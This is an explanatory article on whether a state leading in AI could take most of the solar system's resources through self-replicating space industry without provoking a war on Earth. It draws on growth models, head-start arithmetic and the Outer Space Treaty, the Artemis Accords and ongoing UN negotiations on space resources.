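# Could an AI-leading state claim outer space resources without provoking war on Earth?

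## What would it mean for a leading AI power to claim space resources?

Space resources are the energy and materials beyond Earth, such as sunlight, the metals in asteroids and the ice at the Moon's poles. No state owns them, and people have so far used little more than the sunlight that powers satellites and some samples of rock. Some researchers who study advanced AI think this could change within a few decades. In their scenario, one state, the AI-leading state, pulls ahead of every rival in AI and in the industry that its AI systems run. It then uses robots to build mines, factories and solar collectors in space faster than anyone else can. By the time its rivals catch up in technology, it holds the best or most of these resources and has gained a lasting advantage without attacking anyone.

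Whether the rivals would allow this is a harder matter, and the people who set out the scenario mostly left it open.

### Where the argument comes from

The AI version of the argument appears in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), a paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI. They argue that states with a temporary technological advantage have often made it last by seizing territory. Russia, for example, grew about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and still owes much of its power to that land. They think the same could happen off Earth on a far larger scale. Whoever took the resources first could come to "utterly dominate others without ever engaging in military actions", without making any other country poorer in absolute terms. Russia is an awkward precedent for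 peaceful expansion, since they attribute its growth partly to better weapons.

In August 2025, MacAskill repeated the argument in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* and on that basis proposed delaying large-scale extraction and restricting resource grabs by treaty or custom. These limits could, for instance, take effect only once the space economy reached one percent of the size of Earth's.

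Tom Davidson named the idea the "Grabbing New Resources Argument" in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He calls the essay speculative and tentative. It covers only the economics and expressly sets aside whether other countries would intervene militarily. MacAskill and Moorhouse briefly address intervention, writing that if an exclusive grab clearly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to step in while they still could. They also warn, in discussing shifts of power generally, that fast technological change could tempt a leading power to fight before a challenger overtakes it.

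People who work on space policy have had similar ideas without considering AI. *Scramble for the Skies* (2020), by the strategist Peter Garretson and Namrata Goswami, is about great-power competition to control the resources of outer space. *Proposing a Peacetime Doctrine for USSF Domain Development* (2025), a paper on the US Space Force from the American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, warns that the United States could "lose without fighting" by giving up influence and leverage while it prepares for a war that may never come. The work on AI adds a reason to think that the contest could be short and one-sided.

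### Decisive advantage and the industrial explosion

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all other actors if it chooses. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 described a level of advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". Most later writers have thought of it in military terms. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) connects it with new weapons and with cyberattacks that might disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats it mainly as military superiority, but lists how to reach it without violence as an open research question. Taking the solar system's resources may be one such way.

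A decisive strategic advantage is defined by what its holder could do, so a state that controlled most of the Sun's energy would have one even if it used that energy only to run data centres. Other states would have to live with that advantage whatever the holder intended, so a claim that harms nobody when it is made could still frighten them.

An industrial explosion is very fast growth in physical production once AI and robots can build more robots and factories. Today, machines need people to run, repair and supply them, so a shortage of workers eventually limits what more machines can add. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this limit would disappear if AI could do the mental work and robots the physical work, because machines could then mine the ore, make the parts and assemble more machines. They expect growth to start gradually because people would have to help build the first capable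 robots. A state claiming space resources could multiply a small early presence if such an explosion happened, but would otherwise have only a few expensive outposts.

Robot factories that make solar collectors could also make weapons. In "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories producing millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. A rival who saw such factories spreading could not be sure whether they would make solar collectors or weapons next year.

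### What is out there

Sunlight is by far the largest resource in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, and a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, could capture some of the rest. As Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) explains, solar panels in the right Earth orbits get stronger and steadier light than panels on the ground, and several technology companies have announced plans to put AI data centres there.

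Asteroids hold metals that are scarce on Earth, but spacecraft have so far brought back only samples. An undated forum essay, *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, treats asteroids as the most plausible raw material for a Dyson swarm, in which the first solar collectors would power the mining needed to build more.

Lunar ice is much more limited. In *No cities on the Moon*, the astrophysicist McDowell (2026) estimates that the permanently shadowed regions near the poles may hold roughly a billion tons of water. With recycling as good as the International Space Station's, that would support a million people for only about a century, while power would not be a serious constraint. A robotic industry would need less drinking water but would have other uses for the ice. A 2016 paper from NASA's Kennedy Space Center, summarised in Clark's AI research newsletter (*Import AI 480*, 2026),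 notes that polar ice also contains carbon and nitrogen compounds that a lunar factory could make into plastics and rubber.

Location matters as well as quantity. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, single out the best sites on the Moon and certain bands of Earth orbit, which a first mover could fill with data centres. Location also matters for collecting sunlight, and *3 stages of competition for the long term future* points out that collectors close to the Sun can shade those farther out. The solar system is too big for any state to use up soon, so early competition would be over the few places that everyone wants first.

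Activity is still modest. *The road to the asteroid belt runs through the Moon* (McElroy and Smagula, 2026) reports that a crew flew around the Moon in April 2026 and that NASA plans a landing no earlier than 2028, followed by a base at the south pole. McElroy and Smagula expect much of the technology for staying on the Moon to carry over to asteroid mining. China is also working towards a permanent lunar presence.

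### Three meanings of "claim"

A state can claim part of the Moon in three ways, and rivals would have different grounds for objecting to each.

A leading AI power could declare sovereignty over territory in space, for example by announcing that a crater at the lunar south pole is now national territory. Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids this. Recent American policy avoids that step, at least in its wording. *How do we settle the final frontier?* (Salter, 2026) quotes a White House proclamation of 3 November 2026 that declares the solar system "open to exploration, development, use" and permanent presence by American citizens. The quoted passage does not claim title to any place.

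A leading AI power can extract resources and own what it extracts, or let its companies do so. A firm that mined ice from a polar crater could own and sell the water, but it would not own the crater. Salter reports that SpaceX's stock-market filing describes larger plans of this kind, for lunar factories that would build satellites from lunar materials. According to *Space governance*, a profile by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, the United States, Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have laws that support private rights in space resources.

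A state can also occupy a place so that others cannot use it. A base on a well-lit lunar ridge beside a shadowed, icy crater would have this effect. NASA's planned base, for which the agency has promised roughly $20 billion over seven years, would keep others from using the ground it covers even without a territorial claim.

Davidson's term "grabbing" could refer to any of these acts. An AI-leading state would probably gain little from declaring sovereignty, which would add nothing to its output and give its rivals a clear breach of law to protest. Extraction and occupation would bring the material gain. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe something similar when they suggest that a leader might build huge solar farms in space or on the high seas, creating a presence that others would find hard to challenge even though its legality was unclear.

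### The premises and the evidence for them

Set out in steps, the argument has five premises:

1. One state gains a temporary lead in AI and in the industry that AI runs.
2. Space resources are vast, and nobody owns them.
3. The lead allows that state to take a disproportionate share of them.
4. The state can keep its share after its rivals catch up.
5. The rivals do not go to war to stop it.

If all five hold, the state turns a temporary lead into a decisive strategic advantage without a terrestrial war, meaning armed conflict on Earth between major powers. The term excludes sabotage, sanctions and attacks confined to space. This distinction is useful, but such actions could easily escalate into a terrestrial war. Armed forces rely on satellites to warn them of missile launches, and 80,000 Hours notes that a country that lost those satellites would be much less sure whether it was under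 attack, and so more likely to escalate.

The evidence for a temporary lead comes from observing the AI industry and from economic models. Observers can measure the current gap between the leading countries' AI systems, but not yet whether a lead in software would become a lead in robots and factories. Davidson gives reasons to doubt that it would. Rivals can take apart a chip or a robot and copy it, and the leader's own companies would want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. A long head start would also be unlikely if, as a commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* says, every power with self-replicating machines would start using them at once because a delay of even a year could be ruinous.

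The firmest part of the argument is that the resources are vast and unowned, which astronomy and treaty texts support. Physicists know the Sun's output well, but McDowell's billion tons is a less certain estimate of what may be there.

No state has taken a disproportionate share of space, so the argument that one could rests on engineering models and conjecture. Davidson says a key uncertainty is whether the race for these resources would be winner-takes-all. A country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of the new resources, particularly if other countries foresaw the consequences of letting it take everything. Low entry costs could make a monopoly even harder to achieve. The 2016 NASA paper proposed starting a self-sustaining lunar industry with 12 to 41 tonnes of equipment, which Clark estimates would cost $1.5 billion to $4.2 billion to deliver on SpaceX's Starship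 rocket. Both the leading state and several of its rivals could easily afford this.

A weaker form of Davidson's argument holds even if every country takes only a share of space resources proportionate to its output. Suppose a state already produces 90 percent of world output because its technology is far ahead. It will eventually run out of new technology to discover, and the others will catch up. But if it has taken 90 percent of the solar system's resources by then, they will still be far behind in wealth, and its existing dominance will be permanent.

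Whether a state could keep its share is a question of engineering and of the history of earlier claims to unowned places. Stone and colleagues estimate that a first mover who merely occupied the best orbits and lunar sites would raise a follower's costs by about 5 to 7 percent, which would not keep a determined state out. The first mover would have to use force to shut rivals out altogether, and the method Stone and colleagues examine is destroying rockets as they launch from Earth. The last two premises are therefore in tension, because the more a state relies on force to keep its share, the less likely its rivals are to leave it in peace.

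No direct evidence supports the premise that rivals would not go to war. The nearest substitutes are the history of Antarctica and the oceans, the record of territorial grabs, and theories of why states fight when they expect to grow weaker. Davidson suggests one point in the premise's favour, which is that the leader might find a way to commit credibly to respecting other countries' sovereignty, giving them less to fear from its growth.

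### The main positions

In the most optimistic view for the leading state, space offers a peaceful path to dominance, because the state can take what nobody owns without giving anyone sufficient reason to fight.

The opposing view is that rivals would foresee the outcome of this path and block it. This view assumes only that rivals can look ahead and still have the means to act, not that they are aggressive.

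A third group doubts that space would decide anything, since growth on Earth could settle the matter first. Davidson argues in his essay that if AI allows an economy to turn its output into more labour, and that labour into more output, growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. A country or trading bloc with more than half of world output could then leave the rest behind, provided that it stopped them from copying its technology. In the discussion under *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a commenter called Tom, evidently Davidson, guessed that Earth has so much room for such growth that a leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage without going to space, though he said he might be wrong.

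A lead on Earth may not settle which country ends up ahead. Growth on Earth may reach a limit while construction in space continues, so a country far behind on Earth could overtake the leader by putting all its resources into a Dyson swarm. The AI-leading state would then be the one deciding whether to fight.

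## How much could space resources add to a lead, and how fast?

The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and almost none of it reaches Earth. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with an area of πR², where R is Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. By the time sunlight has travelled the distance d to Earth, about 149.6 million km, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth's share is the first area divided by the second:

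πR² / 4πd² = (R/d)² / 4 ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is about one part in 2.2 billion. Writers on AI strategy state the figure loosely. Davidson's essay for Forethought gives "less than 1 billionth", which is correct. The figure "around two-billionths" also appears in this literature and, taken literally, is more than four times too high.

Earth's small share of the Sun's output is about 170,000 trillion watts, roughly 10,000 times what people now use. Energy use would have to double about 13 times to equal all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and another 31 times to equal the Sun's whole output. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) treats these as limits that a steadily growing economy would reach in turn. After using up Earth's fuels and sunlight, it would have to build collectors elsewhere, and once it was using all of the Sun's output, it would have to go to other stars.

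Even if a state captured only a thousandth of the Sun's light, with collectors that were 10 percent efficient, it would have about two billion times as much energy as humanity uses today. That would not necessarily make it two billion times as rich, because it would also need materials, machines and some use for the power.

### Industry that copies itself

Rockets could not carry a Dyson swarm from Earth, so every serious proposal relies on machines that build more machines from material already in space. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) models how this could begin on the Moon. This is the NASA plan whose delivery cost Clark estimated.

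In their model, rockets first land about 7.7 tonnes of equipment on the Moon: diggers, chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three robots. People on Earth operate the robots remotely. The diggers supply about 20 kg of soil an hour, from which the other machines make about 4 kg of parts. The robots assemble these parts into a second generation of machines, which is cruder than the first and 2.5 times as heavy because it is made of poor alloys.

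Later generations make better materials and more of their own electronics. The third makes 90 percent of its electronics and the sixth makes all of them, so nothing more has to come from Earth. Engineers call this full closure. Without it, even tiny computer chips would become too expensive to launch as the industry kept doubling.

The whole process takes about 20 years. If rockets land 12 tonnes in total, the Moon ends up with 156 tonnes of machinery and 60 robots. If they land 41 tonnes and the machines work faster, it could have 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. Metzger and colleagues then assume that the industry triples every year, so it would pass the energy use of the United States about 11 years later. They warn that the first nation to control such an industry would have "a perpetual lead in industrial power".

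The model is a spreadsheet, presented as a very rough assessment. It leaves out the cost of developing the technology and paying the remote operators. Its results are also sensitive to printer speed. The main results assume 0.5 kg an hour, but commercial printers at the time printed 0.10 to 0.15 kg an hour. At that speed, each generation might need ten years to build the next.

Sunlight matters just as much. Machines on a well-lit ridge near a lunar pole might run 70 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent nearer the equator. In the model, this difference changes the industry's final size more than tenfold. A state that occupied the best ridges would therefore gain faster growth as well as land.

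AI would help most by reducing how much people have to supervise robots in space. In *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, Metzger (2016) explains that if people have to operate every machine, the cost of their labour limits the size of the industry. Rapid growth can begin only when the robots need little supervision, and Metzger expects a coalition of nations to need two to four decades to reach that point. A state with much better AI might get there sooner, but it would still have to learn how to refine metal and make parts on the Moon, which nobody has done.

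### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) give the best-known timetable for a Dyson swarm in *Eternity in six hours*. They were studying why we see no sign of aliens, and wanted to show that a civilisation could gather enough energy to spread between galaxies, so they needed to show only that a swarm was physically possible.

Their plan is to take the planet Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors. It rests on five assumptions:

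- The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch as useful power.
- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A tenth of the power goes into throwing material off the planet, and the rest goes into processing or is lost.
- Turning the material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable.

Growth is so fast because, in the first cycle, one square kilometre of solar collectors would lift enough material in five years to make nearly 700 more. A square kilometre at Mercury's distance receives about 9 billion watts of sunlight. Of this, 3 billion watts become useful power, and 300 million watts of that power go into lifting material. Launching a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 million joules, so the collectors can lift about 33 kg a second. Half of that material becomes new collectors, which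 weigh about 4 kg per square metre.

Those collectors send back power to mine more material for more collectors, and Mercury is gone in 31 years and 85 days. Most of the material leaves in the last four years. Armstrong and Sandberg say that the details hardly matter as long as this feedback works, because a few more cycles would make up for any error.

Waste heat could rule out this timetable, however. Lifting most of Mercury's mass off the planet in four years would take an average of about 1.4 × 10²² watts, and the model assumes processing and losses would take nine times as much. If the machines released all that heat at Mercury's surface, the surface would become hotter than the Sun's. The final years would have to go more slowly, or most of the processing would have to happen elsewhere. Asteroids would be easier to keep cool, since many small bodies have more surface area than one large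 body of the same total mass.

In a forum essay that adapts the model to asteroids, the first mover's array of collectors grows to about 80 times its original size after four years and about 150 times after five. A rival who wanted to catch up at once would have to start with an array that large. If the first mover had spent $500 million, a rival starting four years later would need $40 billion.

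A major government could afford $40 billion, although building so many collectors quickly might be harder than paying for them. If growth continued at the same pace for another four years, the follower would need 6,400 times the original investment, or $3.2 trillion. Rivals would have a few years, but probably not a decade, in which they could catch up by spending more.

Rivals with self-replicating machines of their own would probably not wait even that long. But such machines may be far off. One reader of the essay thought today's technology was about as far from an automated mine in deep space as a medieval blacksmith was from a modern battery factory. A crash programme could develop the technology sooner, but it would have to be bigger than Apollo, and other governments would notice it. Growth could also stall because of a shortage of one item, such as onboard computers or the argon that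 some spacecraft use as propellant.

### What a head start is worth

Suppose that two states start with the same equipment and grow at the same rate, but one starts earlier. If the head start is L and the doubling time is T, the leader is always 2^(L/T) times as large as the follower. Its share of their combined total is

2^(L/T) / (1 + 2^(L/T))

If the lead is six months and the doubling time is one year, the leader is 1.41 times as large as its rival and has about 59 percent of the total. If the doubling time is one month, the leader is 64 times as large and has about 98 percent. The table gives the leader's share for other cases.

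| Doubling time | 4-month lead | 6-month lead | 7-month lead | 14-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 50% | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 1 year | 56% | 59% | 60% | 69% |
| 7.6 months | 59% | 63% | 65% | 78% |
| 3 months | 72% | 80% | 83% | 96% |
| 1 month | 94% | 98% | 99% | over 99.9% |

These shares stay the same while both states keep growing. They become final when nothing is left to take, provided each state keeps what it has.

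National economies have taken roughly thirty years to double in recent history. Tripling every year, as in the lunar model, means doubling every 7.6 months, and the forum essay's 80-fold growth in four years implies almost the same doubling time. Davidson estimates a doubling time of about one year just after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do people's mental work, but later added that a burst of progress in AI software could shorten it. High-tech factories now take one to three years to build. Fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week, which shows that much faster copying is physically possible, but nobody has built industrial machinery that copies itself nearly that fast.

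The 4-, 7- and 14-month leads in the table are based on how far Chinese AI models have trailed American ones. The research organisation Epoch AI found that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind the best American ones since 2023, and that the gap had ranged from four to 14 months. In 2026 the gap seems to have been at the low end of this range. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January, and Chinese firms make many of the leading open-weight models. The German broadcaster DW reported in the summer that China lagged by "just a few months".

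A state with a seven-month lead would end up with 90 percent of the total if industry doubled about every two months, and 99 percent if it doubled about every month. At Davidson's one-year doubling time, the state would get only 60 percent. The present AI gap would therefore give the leader a larger share but not dominance, unless industry grew several times faster than in either the lunar or the asteroid model.

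A lead in AI models may also not produce an equal lead in industry. The formula assumes equal starting points, but a rival that began with twice as many robots and factories would cancel out a head start of one doubling time. This could matter for China. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) summarises Stanford's AI Index, which found that the best US and Chinese models were only 2.7 percent apart and that China was ahead in robots. The 2.7 percent is a difference in test scores, so the formula cannot use it as a length of time.

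### If bigger economies grow faster

The formula also assumes that both states grow at the same rate. Their rates would differ if growth became superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Davidson thinks this could happen once AI does both mental and physical work, but most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

Davidson illustrates the idea with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), in which Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Under this equation, an economy that is twice as big has twice the percentage growth rate. If one country starts with 60 percent of world output and another with 40 percent, the second country's output has only tripled by the time the equation gives the first infinite output. No real economy could produce infinite output, but the first country could have more than 99 percent of world output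 before it reached a physical limit.

The United States has about 25 percent of world output. If the countries producing the other 75 percent traded freely among themselves, they would form the larger economy and outgrow it. Davidson therefore sets the threshold at more than half of world output. He thinks the United States could reach that, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

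Leaving the world market would hurt the leader too, since no country makes everything needed to produce advanced chips. In one of Davidson's examples, a sudden end to trade cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A country whose output doubled every year would make up this loss in less than two years, and might think lasting dominance worth it.

Rivals could still catch up by copying the leader, which Davidson considers the best objection to the argument. Some readers replied that copying might be too slow. If AI made the leader's research 100 times as fast, six months would bring 50 years of ordinary progress, and human engineers taking apart the leader's machines would always be studying obsolete ones. That reply depends on the rivals having much worse AI. If their AI were only a few months behind, it could speed up the copying too. This is the more likely case, given the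 current gap between American and Chinese models.

### Keeping a lead or enlarging it

Davidson distinguishes two ways space could affect a lead. If each country takes new resources in proportion to its output, space only makes the leader's existing share permanent. If the race is winner-takes-all, space also enlarges that share, and a country with 60 percent of world output might end up with more than 90 percent of the solar system.

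The head-start formula suggests when each of these outcomes would happen. If the doubling time is much longer than the lead, starting first makes little difference, and countries would get shares roughly proportional to the industry they brought with them. If the lead covers several doubling times, the race becomes winner-takes-all, even if the leader never interferes with anyone. The first arrival could gain a further advantage from well-lit ridges and orbits close to the Sun, or from blocking rivals' launches.

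Rivals would find it hard to judge in time how much space resources could add to a lead. They could measure the leader's output and the gap between AI models, but they would not know the doubling time of an industry that did not yet exist. Depending on that doubling time, the same six-month lead could leave rivals with 41 percent of the solar system or with 2 percent.

The sunlight figures give some support to Davidson's guess that growth on Earth could decide the outcome before space resources matter. Collectors on less than 2 percent of the oceans or deserts could supply about 100 times as much energy as people use now. That would allow energy use to double between six and seven times, and using all the sunlight that reaches Earth would allow 13 doublings. If output doubled every year and energy use kept pace, a leader could grow for perhaps a decade before running short of energy.

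Whether a decade would be enough for the leader to become unbeatable depends on how growth works. If growth is superexponential, and the leader has more than half of world output and can stop others from copying it, it may be unbeatable before it leaves Earth. If every country grows at the same rate, their shares of world output will be the same after ten years, and the contest will still be undecided when they expand into space.

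Earth also has less room for growth than the amount of sunlight alone would allow. Few governments would let factories and solar farms cover their land and seas. Nuclear fusion plants wouldn't need solar collectors, but they would still give off heat. If they produced half as much power as the sunlight that falls on Earth, the planet would warm by tens of degrees. A state might therefore want to move its industry off Earth well before it completed all 13 doublings.

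### When off-world industry could pay

Data centres may be the first large industry to move into Earth orbit. Their appeal there is cheap power, since a solar panel in the right orbit yields three to five times as much energy as one at a good site on the ground. The drawback is the price of launch, which Forethought's 2026 study of orbital data centres puts at roughly $1,500 per kilogram.

The study identifies three thresholds. At about $250 per kilogram, solar power in orbit would cost the same as off-grid, round-the-clock solar power on Earth. At about $100, an orbital data centre as a whole could match the cost of one on the ground. At about $50, solar power in orbit would be cheaper than any source now available on Earth.

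Whether prices fall that far depends on SpaceX's Starship rocket. If SpaceX could use each booster and upper stage ten times, launch would cost about $93 per kilogram, and with 25 uses it would cost about $51. By early 2026 the company had flown a booster twice but had not recovered an upper stage for reuse.

Even at $50, the savings would be moderate. One gigawatt of data centre capacity would cost about $30.3 billion over five years in orbit, compared with $36.8 billion for the cheapest option on Earth. Computing hardware accounts for $25.6 billion of each figure, and it would still come from factories on Earth. Orbital data centres could give a state a reason to build up its presence in space, but they would not copy themselves, so their number would grow only as fast as people on Earth could make chips and launch them.

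Estimates of timing vary widely. In Forethought's slow scenario, companies put about 4 gigawatts of computing into orbit in 2031, compared with the roughly 100 gigawatts that forecasters expect on Earth by 2030. In the fast scenario, up to 100 gigawatts are running in orbit by the end of 2030. That would require more than 10,000 launches in a year, while current American site approvals allow Starship 145 a year. Bain & Company's *Orbital Data Centers Beyond the Grid* expects growth to begin in the early 2030s.

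These estimates may be too favourable to space. Forethought assumes that about 9 percent of chips fail each year. Because nobody can repair them in orbit, 38 percent of the computing capacity would be lost within five years. A reader commenting on Forethought's study objected that the 9 percent rate assumes chips fail no more often in orbit than on Earth, and that a satellite may wear out while its hardware is still useful.

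None of the scenarios includes transformative AI. Forethought thinks such AI could make the move to space happen sooner, but could also delay it, because a state trying to grow quickly might burn Earth's oil and gas first.

One country is years ahead in launch, unlike in AI. Forethought estimates that Starship's closest competitors are three to five years behind, and does not expect China's comparable rocket, the Long March 9, to fly before 2030. If both sides' space resources doubled every year, a four-year lead would give the leader 94 percent of the total.

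That lead would matter most for projects that need thousands of launches, such as fleets of data centres. A self-copying lunar industry would need very few. Metzger and colleagues estimate that landing one tonne near a lunar pole requires putting about four tonnes into Earth orbit, so their 41 tonnes of equipment would require 164 tonnes in orbit, roughly what one Starship can carry. A rival with older and more expensive rockets could launch that much too, but it would also need robots good enough to do the work.

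## Does space law allow a state to take these resources?

Under international law, every state has the right to use the Moon and asteroids, but none may own them. Governments disagree about where use ends and ownership begins, and that line determines how much a leading AI power could lawfully take.

Both rules come from the *Outer Space Treaty* (1967), whose parties include the United States, Russia, China and more than a hundred other states. According to *Star Wars*, an essay from the British think tank Common Wealth, the negotiators treated space as belonging to no one and everyone so that no country could gain an outsized strategic advantage over its Cold War adversaries. An AI-leading state that took most of the solar system would gain such an advantage. Lawyers read a treaty's words in light of its purpose, so this history favours a strict reading. But no article of the treaty limits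 how rich or powerful a state may become in space.

### The treaty's main rules

Article I makes outer space free for all states to explore and use, "without discrimination of any kind". It also guarantees free access to all areas of celestial bodies, a term the treaty does not define. Exploration and use must be "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", but the article contains no method for sharing the benefits.

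Under the non-appropriation rule in Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, no state may make outer space or a celestial body its own by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". A state therefore cannot acquire territory there as states once did on Earth, by settling an unowned place and governing it for long enough. The ground under a Moon base would not become national territory, however long the base stood.

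A state cannot get round the ban by acting through companies. Article VI makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and continuously supervise them. Most lawyers conclude that a company cannot acquire a crater that its government could not.

Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it, and owners keep whatever they land or build on a celestial body. A state would therefore own its lunar base and mining robots, but not the site.

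Article IX requires states to act "with due regard" to one another's interests. If a state has reason to believe its plans would cause potentially harmful interference with other states' peaceful activities, it must consult them before going ahead. A state that expects to suffer interference may also request consultations. Neither provision gives other states a veto, so a state may proceed with its plans if the talks fail.

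Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty lets other states' representatives visit any installation on a celestial body if they give reasonable notice and allow visits in return. A rival could use this right to find out whether a lunar factory was making solar collectors or weapons, which would matter legally because Article IV bans military bases and weapons tests there. Neither rule applies to a factory in open space, where the treaty bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

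Any party may leave the Outer Space Treaty under Article XVI by giving one year's written notice. It does not have to give a reason.

### Who owns what a miner digs up?

The word "resources" does not appear in the treaty. At the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* in April 2026, the American delegate argued that Article II covers the Moon itself but not material removed from its place on or below the surface. On this reading, the freedom of use in Article I permits the removal.

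Supporters often compare mining in space to fishing on the high seas. No state owns the open ocean, but a crew owns the fish it catches, and nobody treats the catch as a claim to the water.

Opponents think the phrase "by any other means" creates a wider ban. They argue that mining is a kind of use and that ore is part of the celestial body, so a state that may not own the Moon may not own the ore it extracts there. Russia's delegate told the same session that resources are an integral part of outer space, so every principle governing space applies to them. He objected in particular to national laws that allow the appropriation of extracted minerals.

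Ore does not replenish as fish do, and a mine may occupy its site for decades, which weakens the comparison with fishing. Deep-seabed mining is a closer match, and states negotiated separate rules for it. However, the strict reading is hard to reconcile with past practice. Apollo astronauts brought back 382 kg of lunar rock and soil, and other governments have treated it as American property. This suggests that removing material is not always appropriation, though taking a few hundred kilograms for scientists is a poor precedent for selling thousands of tonnes.

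Germany took a position between the two in April. Its delegate said the treaty gives good grounds for research and for limited use of resources to support a mission, but that broader extraction raises important legal questions. By that standard, a crew on the Moon could melt polar ice for drinking water, but the legality of a lunar industry that tripled every year would soon be uncertain.

Colombia's delegate warned that extraction could lead to "de facto appropriation" by those with the greatest capacity. If that is right, extracting each tonne could be lawful even if extracting the total was not. But the treaty sets no tonnage or share of a resource at which use would become appropriation.

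### The Moon Agreement, national laws and the Artemis Accords

The Moon Agreement of 1979 was an attempt to settle the matter. It makes the Moon, the other bodies of the solar system and their natural resources "the common heritage of mankind". Its parties agree to set up an international regime for exploiting these resources when this is about to become feasible, with the benefits shared equitably.

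The Moon Agreement's common-heritage rule would be the strongest legal barrier to a resource grab if the leading space powers had accepted it. Fewer than twenty states are parties to the agreement, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. Saudi Arabia joined, but its withdrawal took effect in January 2024. Canada's delegate pointed out in April 2026 that the rule does not apply to most states. He said it differs from the phrase "province of all mankind" in Article I of the Outer Space Treaty, which in Canada's view means that everyone may use what is in space.

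Several states have instead passed their own laws. A 2015 US act gives US citizens the right to own, transport and sell the space resources they obtain, but disclaims sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021.

According to the Stimson Center's *The Booming Wild West Space Economy Faces a Rules Deficit*, the American, Emirati and Luxembourg laws appear inconsistent with the treaty. Canada takes the opposite view, arguing that Article VI requires a government to authorise and supervise its companies, so it needs a law before they start mining. South Africa's delegate argued that national laws can regulate a state's own companies but cannot settle a question that other states still contest. China and Russia do not have to recognise a company's title to lunar metal even if an American court does.

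National laws could still change what the treaty means in practice. Under the general law of treaties, what states do after signing can settle the meaning of an unclear provision if it shows that the parties agree on that meaning. The United States has been building such agreement through the Artemis Accords, a set of political commitments on space exploration that it launched with seven partners in 2020. By April 2026, 63 countries had signed, according to El Dispensador's *Principles for a Safe, Peaceful, and Prosperous Future in Space* (2026), a blog repost of a NASA notice.

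Signatories of the Artemis Accords affirm that extracting resources does not "inherently" amount to national appropriation. This wording leaves open the possibility that some extraction would break the rule against appropriation, perhaps because of its scale or because it shuts others out. *Governing Outer Space* (Sandler, 2025) notes that the Accords are not binding and do not include all the major spacefaring powers. China and Russia have not signed, so the 63 signatures do not show that the parties to the Outer Space Treaty agree with this reading.

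The Accords also provide for safety zones, which are areas around a space installation where the operator asks others to notify it and coordinate before they act. There is a sound practical reason for them, since a spacecraft landing on the Moon throws up fast-moving dust that can damage nearby equipment. Under the Accords, the zones should be temporary, suit the activity inside them and respect free access. Each operator decides the size of its own zone, and other states have no legal duty to stay out.

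### The UN negotiations

A working group of the UN space committee is trying to agree on principles for space resource activities. The group is due to finish in 2027, according to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs page *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*. The General Assembly could then adopt the principles as a resolution. The principles would be recommendations, and Britain wants the text to use "should" instead of "shall" to make that clear.

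*Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, by the group's chair and vice-chair (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025), separates the clauses that had general support in July 2025 from those that did not. States broadly agreed that everyone is free to carry out resource activities, and that these must not amount to appropriation and must preserve free access. They also broadly accepted a duty of due regard towards countries that cannot yet take part but may wish to later, which would include rivals of an AI-leading state.

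The disputed clauses deal with the hardest questions. One repeats almost word for word the Accords' position that extraction is not inherently appropriation. Others would permit temporary safety zones, or require states not to exhaust a site's resources or destroy a celestial body. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) records that the extraction clause still lacked common support in the October 2025 draft.

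According to the United Nations transcript, the group agreed in April 2026 to circulate a consolidated text by early September and to hold up to six more meetings, starting on 24 September. In *Space Resource Activities in the UN*, Vylegzhanin and Muntian (2025), of MGIMO University in Moscow, expect the principles to attract wide support as a compromise but to leave the fundamental disagreements unresolved.

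The American delegate called it "counterproductive" to discuss sharing the benefits of resources that nobody has yet extracted on a large scale. Waiting avoids writing rules for an industry that may develop differently than expected. However, a state already extracting on a large scale would have much more to lose by sharing.

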